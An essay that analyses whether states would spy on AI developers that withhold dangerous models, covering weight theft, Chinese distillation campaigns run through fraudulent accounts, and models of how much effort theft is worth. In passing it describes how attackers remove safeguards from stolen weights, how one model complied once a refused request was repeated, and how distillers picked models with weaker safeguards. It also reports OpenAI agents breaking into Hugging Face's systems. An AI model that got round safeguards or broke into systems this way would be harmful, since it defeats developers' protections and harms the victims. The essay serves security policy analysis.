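# State espionage against AI developers that withhold a dangerous model

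## What is a withheld model, and why might a state try to steal it?

A withheld model is a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model that nobody outside its developer can buy, query or download, though the developer may run it internally and announce that it exists. Some developers withhold models for ordinary commercial reasons. Others fear that outsiders would misuse the model, for instance to break into the computer systems of hospitals and utilities. A foreign government that wants the same abilities can try to build an equivalent or secretly take a copy. If it leans towards taking a copy, its intelligence services have a reason to concentrate on the one developer that holds the original.

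### Weights, and who can reach them

A spy would copy the file that holds the model's weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on. Training adjusts these numbers, using a very large amount of computation, until the model gives useful outputs, so the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs and, according to RAND, would need only two more things. One is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the model's architecture, its structure before training begins, which the thief might infer from the weights.

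A copy of the weights has the same abilities as the original on any adequate hardware. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer can still use its model and may not notice the theft. The most likely sign is the size of the transfer. The weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) run to terabytes, which RAND expects to make theft easier to detect or prevent. Know-how is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, with techniques and design knowledge, which are spread across code, documents and researchers' heads and can leak in a conversation.

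The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts models into seven levels of access, but four categories are enough for thinking about espionage.

| State | Who can use the model | What a rival state can openly obtain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | The weights | DeepSeek R1 |
| Public product or API | Customers, through an app or an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from their own software | Outputs | GPT-5 |
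| Restricted release | A short list of approved partners | Nothing, unless it is a partner | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Withheld | The developer's own staff | Nothing | Flamingo, a Google model |

In practice, the line between withholding a model and releasing it is not always clear. Developers often let government bodies or safety organisations test a model that nobody else can use. A developer can also change how it releases a model or a whole product line. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, whose Qwen models have been among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, released its latest flagship without the weights. For a rival that is not on the partner list, restricted release is much like withholding, except that each partner's staff and systems give a spy another possible way in.

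### What developers count as dangerous

Developers define "dangerous capability" in their policy documents, usually by the harm a model could enable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It is "Critical" if, with no human help, it can find and build working exploits of every severity for zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires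 safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

A developer that cannot yet meet its own safeguards has reason to hold a model back, but developers may also do so when no rule requires it. The American developer Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners largely because of the model's hacking ability, and its *System Card* (2026) states that the decision did not stem from its scaling policy. The same ability can help engineers find and fix flaws, so a restricted release can give defenders a head start. The commentator thezvi recalls in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had earlier kept GPT-2 from the public at first as a general precaution, and that the model turned out to be harmless. A decision to withhold a model is stronger evidence of what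 the developer fears than of what the model can do.

### How an intelligence service chooses its targets

Governments generally want to know more than their intelligence services can find out, so someone has to rank what they want and turn it into orders. A collection requirement is a formal order to an intelligence service to obtain a named item or piece of information. The CIA's *Centralized Reqs in DIA*, an article on American defence intelligence, describes a three-layer system. A manual of August 1962 brought together general requirements previously scattered over 61 documents, collection guides turned these into more detailed needs, and specific requirements then ordered someone to collect. For AI, a general requirement might cover foreign progress in the field, while a specific one might be to obtain the weights of one model from a named developer. How Chinese or Russian services word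 such orders today is not public, but they also have to choose what to collect.

A requirement does not always lead to spying. Staff first check whether the files already hold the answer, or whether somebody has asked before. If the item is on sale, an official can buy it. Covert collection makes most sense for what a state cannot get any other way, because it uses up people and carries risk. A human source, a person with inside access who passes information to the service, takes time to find and may go to prison if caught. If a service is noticed using a secret software flaw, the vendor may patch it. The government behind the operation may also face diplomatic consequences.

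States have less capacity for some kinds of espionage than for others. RAND describes the most highly resourced state operations as the work of dedicated teams that tailor their research to a single organisation, and adds that even the most advanced states mount them infrequently. Choosing one target for such an operation therefore means neglecting another. For routine intrusions, states build tools and infrastructure once and reuse them, so one more attack takes far fewer resources than building the capability did. RAND cites a press account of 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011 alone. A service working at that scale can add an AI developer without dropping another target. The claim that spies will "concentrate" on a developer is therefore mainly about human sources and the most resource-intensive technical operations.

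### The argument in five claims

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an article on the Mythos release, contains much of the case for expecting more espionage, though not as a chain. It points out that companies in China and Russia get no early access to the model for their own defence, while their governments will fear its use against them. It then predicts that Chinese AI companies will race harder to keep pace, by copying from American models "or any other means available to them". Spelled out in full, and applied to intelligence services, the argument needs five claims:

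1. The rival state knows, or at least suspects, that the model exists.
2. It wants the model.
3. No legitimate access channel reaches the model.
4. Theft is feasible.
5. The rival's intelligence effort therefore moves to the developer that holds the model.

Learning about a withheld model is often the easiest part for a state, because developers publish the information. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It said it was disclosing this for transparency, and in the same post it promised stronger protection for the weights. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the post that the model existed and why it might be worth having. If a developer stays silent, a rival state would need an inside source or a good guess before it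 could make the model an intelligence target.

Whether the rival wants the model depends on what it already has. Ding and Anderson report that China's commerce ministry has drafted an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, and they quote an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5 who thinks Beijing increasingly treats such capabilities as strategic assets. A government that guards these models at home presumably values foreign ones too, but that is an inference, and the wish should weaken as its own developers catch up. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months. The thing to measure is the technological lead, the time a rival would need to reach the same capability by its own work. A lead of a few months may not justify a risky operation that itself takes a year to prepare. (The roles can also be reversed.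 If China holds back its strongest models, American services face the same decision.)

A legitimate access channel is any open way to use or learn from a technology, such as a product, an API, a licence, a purchase, a publication or an exchange visit. Withholding a model closes the product and the API. It therefore also prevents distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, although distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to a Reuters review in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Other channels may stay open. The developer's researchers may have published the key technique, or a competitor may sell something about as good. In either case, the rival can still get much of what it wants legitimately, without the withheld file.

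RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine groups, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired by the developer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Weights have leaked before. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and points to models from Meta and the French company Mistral. It does not attribute either leak to a foreign state, so the leaks are evidence that weights can get out, but not of much about what an intelligence service could do against a guarded model.

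The last claim is the weakest because it does not follow from the other four. A state with a motive and an opportunity may still prefer to fund its own developers, or to steal from a less careful company whose model is nearly as good. It may also bargain, and Just Security expects Mythos to increase China's incentive to negotiate with the United States over AI security. Bengio and colleagues describe closed models as attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, and this would be true even if no developer had ever withheld a model. Evidence for the claim therefore has to show that states direct more effort against this developer than they did before it withheld the model, or than they would have if it had sold access to the same model. Outsiders cannot see what intelligence services are currently assigned to collect, so they have to rely on arrests, reports of intrusions,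 and the archives of services that no longer exist.

### Attempts, successes and harm

Even if the effort does move, more attempts, more successful thefts and more harm from theft are separate outcomes, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. An arrest or a blocked intrusion shows an attempt, but a series of them might mean either that an intelligence service is trying harder or that the developer has become better at catching it.

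RAND notes that if many operations are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single one. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* operations give a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ that the weights get out. To use invented numbers, four operations at 5% each give a total chance of about 18.5%. Suppose that withholding the model draws ten operations instead of four. With no customers to serve, the developer can also cut the weights off from the internet in ways that a public product does not allow. If this lowers each operation's chance of success to 2%, the total is about 18.3%, almost the same as before. If it lowers each chance only to 4%, the total is about 34%. Real operations are not independent, since attackers and defenders both learn from failures, but whether withholding raises or lowers the total risk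 still depends on both the number of operations and each one's chance of success.

The harm from a theft depends on who steals the model and what they do with it. A state that was three months from building the same model gains three months, while a state far behind could gain more but may lack the chips to run the model widely. Bengio and colleagues warn that thieves could strip out the safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company. The damage also depends on whether the thief keeps the file or loses it to somebody worse. Finally, the harm should be measured against what the developer would otherwise have done with the model. If it had published the weights, the rival state would have had them on the first day, along with everyone else.

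## Why would closing legitimate access raise the value of theft?

A stolen copy of a model is worth to a rival state whatever it adds to what the state can already get by other means. Withholding the model removes access through the product, the API and distillation, so the stolen weights become worth more. How much more depends mostly on how well distillation works. The 2026 evidence on that is detailed, but most of it comes from American companies and agencies that want unauthorised distillation stopped.

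### How distillation works

Distillation needs two models, a strong "teacher" and a weaker "student". Engineers send the teacher a large number of prompts, save its answers, discard the poor ones, and train the student to write the same answers itself. Suppose the teacher answers a prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum smaller:

*L* = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

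Here *q* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum is zero only if the student assigns a probability of 1 to every token in the teacher's answer. The engineers don't need to see the teacher's weights.

Google researchers developed the original distillation method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to US Senate testimony by the AI policy researcher Toner (2026). The student model learned from the teacher model's full set of probabilities. Rating a picture as 90% likely to be a dog and 9% likely to be a wolf gives the student more information than the word "dog" alone. Customers of a commercial language model usually see only the finished text, so each answer carries less information and a distiller needs a great many answers. Toner says one common use of distillation today is to create synthetic training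 data, which is written by a model instead of people.

The student's developers can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts at them. The teacher's chain of thought, the working it writes out before a final answer, is especially useful because it shows the student a method as well as a result. The teacher's developers therefore try to hide or summarise it.

Distillation is not improper in itself. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives smaller and more efficient versions of a company's own flagship model as an example of authorised distillation. The dispute is over companies that distil somebody else's model without permission.

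### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for what it calls national security reasons. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, gained access anyway. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. They went through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

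Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers, on a much larger scale.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
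| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The September totals cover different lengths of time, so they can't be used to rank the campaigns by intensity. DeepSeek's campaign averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's about 250,000. The totals also mix several kinds of traffic. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The counts measure a campaign's volume of traffic, and only loosely how much ability the student model gained.

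Bans do not seem to have slowed Alibaba much. After Anthropic shut down one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In an earlier letter to US senators, Anthropic counted nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). If that count and the count of 151 million measure the same traffic, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

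These developers had no legitimate access to Claude. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, they used fraud to get access to the public product, which is cheap, and the usual penalty is a banned account. When even fraud stops working, a distiller may switch to other models, as Zhipu did. It wanted the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top model on general sale, but the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

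When a developer withholds a model, a state can no longer buy access to it or gain access by fraud. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which the general public can use. One would expect this when public access is closed, but it doesn't show whether anyone tried to steal the weights instead.

### The American advisory and China's reply

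The US government had been moving toward a formal accusation for some time. In a February memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, as Mahmood recounts in written testimony to the same committee. In April the White House science adviser sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

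The most detailed official account followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

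The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no independent accounting and work from DeepSeek's technical report. The agencies also link DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models to a list of American models that includes GPT-5. GPT-5 came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so it could have contributed only to later updates.

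The agencies and Anthropic also give different accounts of the distillation of Fable. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. Anthropic describes only one distillation case involving Fable, Zhipu's abandoned attempt. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. If the agencies are right, a rival can still learn a good deal from a well-guarded public model, but if Anthropic's account is complete, good safeguards can prevent much of that learning while the model stays on sale.

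China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry also objected to using security agencies to intervene in ordinary commerce, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports.

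The ministry has a point about the technique, and CyberScoop adds that American developers face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work. But the spokesperson's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the fraudulent accounts, which set the campaigns apart from ordinary distillation. Chinese officials appear to have gone a little further in private. According to an American official cited by The Straits Times, they said at meetings in July that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

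### What distillation recovers and what it misses

Distillation seems to pass on more than the skills a distiller asks about. Anthropic says its research found large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It says the research also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the exchanges contain little on either subject, because general reasoning ability carries over. Anthropic gives no figures for these results, and it has an interest in showing that distillation is a serious threat. The developer's safeguards do not carry over, but a state that wants a hacking tool would have no use for them.

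Distillation cannot supply a large language model's basic abilities. Those come from pretraining, the first stage of development, which uses a very large amount of computing power. Post-training then refines how the model does particular tasks. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation affect post-training, which matters most for updates between flagship models. A distiller still has to pretrain a student model that is good enough to learn from the original model's answers, whereas stolen weights would include the results of both stages.

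A student model trained by distillation also learns only from the questions its developers think to ask, and it starts late because outsiders can't collect answers until the teacher is available. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. That gap exists even with distillation going on. It would presumably be wider without it, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

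Stealing the weights of a model on general sale would save a rival some months and a pretraining run. If the model is withheld, the rival can't distill it, so the stolen weights would also have to supply everything the rival would otherwise have gained from distillation.

### A simple model of effort

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this difference in value could change the amount of spying. It treats the rival state as a single actor that weighs the drawbacks of spying against the gains.

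Say that the weights are worth 100 units to a state that has no other access to the model. If open channels, mainly distillation, already deliver 60 of these, theft adds a value *V* of 40. The state spends effort *e* on theft, at a cost of *c* per unit. Its chance of success is 1 − exp(−*ke*), where *k* stands for how much a unit of effort achieves against the developer's defences. The first units of effort raise the chance quickly and later ones add less and less. The expected net gain is:

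*V*(1 − exp(−*ke*)) − *ce*

It pays to add effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when *kV* exp(−*ke*) = *c*. Solving for *e* gives a best effort of ln(*kV*/*c*)/*k*, and the chance of success is then 1 − *c*/(*kV*). If *kV* is no greater than *c*, even the first unit of effort costs more than it returns, and the state does best not to try. With *c* = 1, the results are:

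| Case | *V* | *k* | Best effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 40 | 0.05 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Withheld | 100 | 0.05 | 32.2 | 0.8 |
| Withheld and better guarded | 100 | 0.02 | 34.7 | 0.5 |

In the simplest form of the argument that withholding a model leads to more espionage, the withheld model differs from the released one only in the value of stealing it. When that value goes up two and a half times, effort to steal the model more than doubles and the chance of success rises from 50% to 80%.

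Better defences bring the chance of success back down to 50%, but effort goes up slightly. The weights are still worth having and each unit of effort achieves less, so the state makes more effort. The developer would see more than twice as much hostile activity as when the model was on sale, but its weights would be no more likely to be stolen. Effort does fall if the defences become good enough. With *V* at 100, it peaks at about 36.8, when *k* is about 0.027. At a *k* of 0.015 it is 27, with a one in three chance of success, and at 0.01 the state gives up.

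The result depends heavily on the guess that distillation delivers 60 units out of 100. If it delivers 80, stealing the released model adds only 20, so the state makes no effort to steal it, and withholding the model raises effort from 0 to 32.2. If distillation delivers only 20, effort is already 27.7 while the model is on sale, and withholding it makes little difference. Withholding should therefore increase effort substantially if Chinese developers owe most of their progress to distillation, and much less if Moonshot's account of its own success is correct.

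Anything else that makes distillation less useful also raises the value of theft, even for a model on general sale. The American agencies advise developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning and requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. Each of these measures reduces the 60 units in the calculation, although it also serves its purpose of keeping the rival further behind.

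### One holder instead of several

By the same calculation, one developer can face more spying even if the state's total effort stays the same. Suppose four developers have equally good models behind equally good defences, and the state needs only one copy. The chance that every attempt fails is exp(−*k*(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + *e*₄)), so only the total effort matters. With *V* at 100 and *k* at 0.05, the best total is still 32.2, which the state could spread as about 8 units on each developer. If only one developer has such a model, all 32.2 units fall on that developer, four times as much as under an even split.

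In practice, the four developers would not be equally well guarded. A state that needs only one copy should put all its effort into the developer with the weakest defences, if effort costs the same everywhere. Zhipu made a similar choice when it switched from Fable to less protected models, though it was after answers rather than weights. With a sole holder, the attacker has no choice of target. This can make theft less likely to succeed if that holder guards its weights better than the weakest of the four would have. By the table's figures, an attacker who can pick a target with a *k* of 0.05 succeeds 80% of the time, while one who has to attack a holder with a *k* of 0.02 succeeds half the time.

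If a competitor sells a nearly equal model, the value of stealing the withheld one falls back towards 40, because rivals can distil the competitor's model instead. The argument for concentration is therefore strongest when the developer is clearly ahead of everyone else. It also depends on the state's effort being scarce or costly. The calculation assumes that every unit of effort costs the same, but if a service has only a few teams capable of such an operation, each further unit would cost more, and its effort would rise less steeply than in the table.

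### Companies distil and intelligence services steal

The argument so far assumes that the same actor distils models and steals weights. In the known campaigns, companies did the distilling because they wanted better commercial products. If Anthropic bans a company's accounts, the company can open new ones or distil another developer's model, but it cannot direct an intelligence service to steal the weights. An intelligence service may have wanted the weights just as much while companies were distilling the model, in which case closing access would not make the weights more valuable to it.

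To include this in the calculation, let φ be the share of the companies' gains from distillation that reaches the state bodies that would use stolen weights. The value of theft while the model is on sale is then 100 − 60φ. If all of the gains reach them (φ = 1), the value is 40 and withholding has the full effect shown in the table. If half of the gains reach them, the value is 70 and the best effort is 25.1, so withholding raises effort by less than a third. If none reach them, the best effort is 32.2 both before and after the model is withheld.

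The official accusations do not establish how large φ is. The American agencies say that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop reports that Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but does not direct it. The Reuters documents in The Straits Times also show open encouragement, but its aim is cheaper AI for Chinese manufacturing. A government can know about distillation and approve of it without asking its spies to step in when it fails.

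There is better evidence that the benefits reach the state. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese organisations use or propose to use distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. A Just Security article on distillation argues that extracted capabilities can flow to the armed forces and intelligence services through military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. Anthropic also found state users sending requests through the companies' relays. One user, whom it assesses as probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were asking Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person, but Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude. Engineers building a case system for a Chinese police bureau used DeepSeek in the same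 way.

Users like these would presumably notice if their tools stopped improving. φ is therefore probably above zero, but much would have to happen between a police bureau's disappointment and an order to steal a file. The Soviet Union had a formal process for turning a failed purchase into a KGB assignment. Neither of Anthropic's disclosures describes anything similar in China.

An intelligence service can also lose access directly, with no company involved. Anthropic's September disclosure includes a group that matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group wanted a working tool, and it used Claude to build and run operations against Ukrainian and European government bodies. It also stole software for a drone's vision system. If a developer withholds a model that is much better at hacking, a service like this cannot get it by opening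 a false account. Stealing the weights then becomes one of the few ways to get the model, and the argument no longer depends on φ.

Theft may also continue when access is open. American officials have for decades accused China of using cyberattacks and insiders to take technology from companies, including companies whose products anyone could buy. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, said in a podcast that he was 90% sure Chinese spies were already inside them. The article reports no evidence for the claim. Even if he is right, that would not show what drew the spies, since both companies sell some models and withhold others.

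Events at the end of 2026 may test the substitution claim. The US government and American AI companies are now closing several channels at once, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes. Alongside the measures against distillation, American chip controls have since November covered some overseas data centres that Chinese developers rent. VOA reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, originally due in November, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If theft replaces lost access, attempts to steal American weights should become more common over the following year. But an increase would be hard to interpret, because the chip controls also make it more expensive for Chinese developers to pretrain their own models, which raises the value of stolen weights whether or not any American developer is withholding a model.

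## What would a rival state gain from stolen weights, and what would it still lack?

The calculation above valued stolen weights at 100 units, a figure that combines several uses. A thief could run the model, remove its safeguards, train other models on its answers, prepare defences against it, or end its owner's monopoly. These uses need very different amounts of computing power, and some would reveal the theft.

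### Running the model

Hacking with an AI model needs little computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens on such a network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $85,000. Real networks are harder to attack, since AISI's has no defenders watching it, and a new withheld model may cost several times as much to run. Even so, an intelligence service could probably support many operations with a modest cluster of chips. It would still need skilled hackers to choose targets and check the model's work.

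The need for secrecy hardly limits this use. The group that resembled Midnight Blizzard had to send its requests to Anthropic, which could study them. A state that holds the weights runs the model on its own machines, so the developer sees no requests and has no account to ban. Victims might find traces of the attack without learning which model the attackers used.

Research takes far more computing power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a thief who used a model on anything like the scale of today's leading models would spend much more on running it than the theft had saved on training. The most valuable model to steal would be one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's research go five times as fast, and thinks a lagging country that stole it could overtake the leader.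 The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also counts models that power AI research among the particularly valuable targets for China. To get that benefit, the state would need chips to run many copies of the model and the experiments they propose. It would also have to tell its best AI researchers about the stolen model, and each additional person who knows could leak the secret.

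### Changing it, copying it and defending against it

Developers protect a public model partly by monitoring requests, filtering them and banning users, but these measures stop working once somebody else holds the weights. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers did not need to do this with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it complied after they repeated a refused request a few times. A small team with some spare chips could therefore probably remove a stolen model's safeguards, and nobody outside would see it happen.

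A state could also train a new model on a stolen model's outputs, a process called distillation. Stolen weights are better for this than any product, because whoever holds them can record the token probabilities and the chain of thought that customers don't see. The state would need computing power to generate the outputs and train the new model. It would also need a competent laboratory, since the gains from distillation probably vary with the distiller's own ability, according to Just Security. The new model could be smaller and cheaper to run than the original, which would suit a country short of chips. Selling it would be risky, though. A company whose product resembles a public model can admit or deny distilling it, but a resemblance to a withheld model would be much harder to explain.

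Defence is a more sympathetic motive. A government could run the stolen model against its own networks to find weaknesses before attackers do and learn what the model's attacks look like. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The computing requirements are again modest, and it is harder to find enough engineers to fix the flaws the model identifies. A ministry can quietly fix its own software, but it has to report a flaw in a foreign product to the manufacturer, which may wonder how the ministry found it. The state's own hackers may also prefer to leave the flaw open.

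### Ending the owner's monopoly

A secret theft ends the owner's monopoly in practice, but it gives the thief no bargaining power until the owner learns of it. Banerjee expects that revealing the theft would harm the thief's diplomatic relations and lead developers to tighten security, which could mean that the thief gets only one chance to steal weights. Hints might be enough to unsettle the owner, though an owner who doubts them can ask for proof.

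Selling access to the model would supply that proof. Banerjee describes how a developer could train a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspect product. He also doubts that a state such as Russia could make money from an API, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. He thinks another state might pay over $100 million for the weights, but less if free models are only a few months behind.

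A government that stole a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction would have good reason to guard the weights, because publishing them would permanently end the monopoly and arm the government's own enemies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that publishing such weights could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could use them too.

### A finished product instead of a design

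*Lock Down the Labs*, in *Situational Awareness*, compares the theft of weights to Nazi Germany getting an exact copy of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Soviet spies got a design, so their country still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. The comparison is accurate in that a state that steals the weights gets a finished model without having to train it. Unlike a bomb, though, a model can be used repeatedly and needs a data centre, so the state can run it only as much as its available chips allow.

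States that stole designs for modern weapons have often been disappointed by the results. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article in International Security, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that copying is worthwhile only if the copier can acquire the necessary laboratories, machines and skills fairly easily, and if the original maker's know-how can be passed on. Both conditions became harder to meet as weapons became more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a small error in any of them can be disastrous.

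The Soviet Union ran into the first problem with submarine propellers. The John Walker spy ring helped it learn how the United States made its quiet ones, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use the information. The second problem is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is not written down and does not travel with a stolen document. The US Navy once failed to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, because few records existed and almost all the experts had left. Success took about ten years and more than $90 million, by Gilli and Gilli's account. (Their newspaper version, The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), gives $69 million.)

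Andrea and Mauro Gilli's main evidence is a comparison of two cases. Imperial Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought within three to five years, although its navy had little access to British know-how and ignored some of the intelligence it did have. China had far more foreign technology, including stolen data, when it tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, but its aircraft was still inferior twenty years after the programme began. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had spent over $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

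Two cases can't settle a general claim, and Chinese aircraft have had years to improve since then. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) finds the argument strong for systems that draw on a wide range of industries but less useful for the many military technologies that are easier to master.

Gilli and Gilli explain why a thief struggles to make a weapon, but their argument mostly does not apply to someone who only wants to run a stolen model. The training is already finished, so the thief does not need whatever unwritten skill went into it. Open-weight models provide a rough test of this, because strangers run them all the time. AISI tested two of them through outside hosts without tuning its methods to them, and thinks this led it to underestimate their abilities only slightly.

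A thief might have more trouble than AISI did. Developers of open models usually publish software and instructions with the weights, while a stolen file could contain little more than numbers. The thief's engineers would then have to work out the architecture and write software to run the model across many chips. Chinese developers already do similar work for their own models. A state without an AI industry would find it harder, and the old argument about laboratories and skills would apply to it.

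### What the file leaves out

According to Banerjee, weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. The thief does not get the training data, the code that prepared it or the records of failed experiments. It can adjust the model it has, but it can't repeat the training and improve on it. When the developer finishes a successor, the thief has to steal again or build one by its own methods. Gilli and Gilli's argument then applies in full, since an AI developer's staff also learn by trial and error and presumably don't write everything down.

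A capable model might itself supply some of what the thief lacks. Banerjee suggests that if the developer trained it on internal documents, the thief could extract trade secrets by asking for them. A commenter on his post doubts that current models were trained on such material. Even without such training, a model good enough at AI research could help the thief reinvent the developer's methods. That would make its weights much more valuable than those of a model that is only good at hacking.

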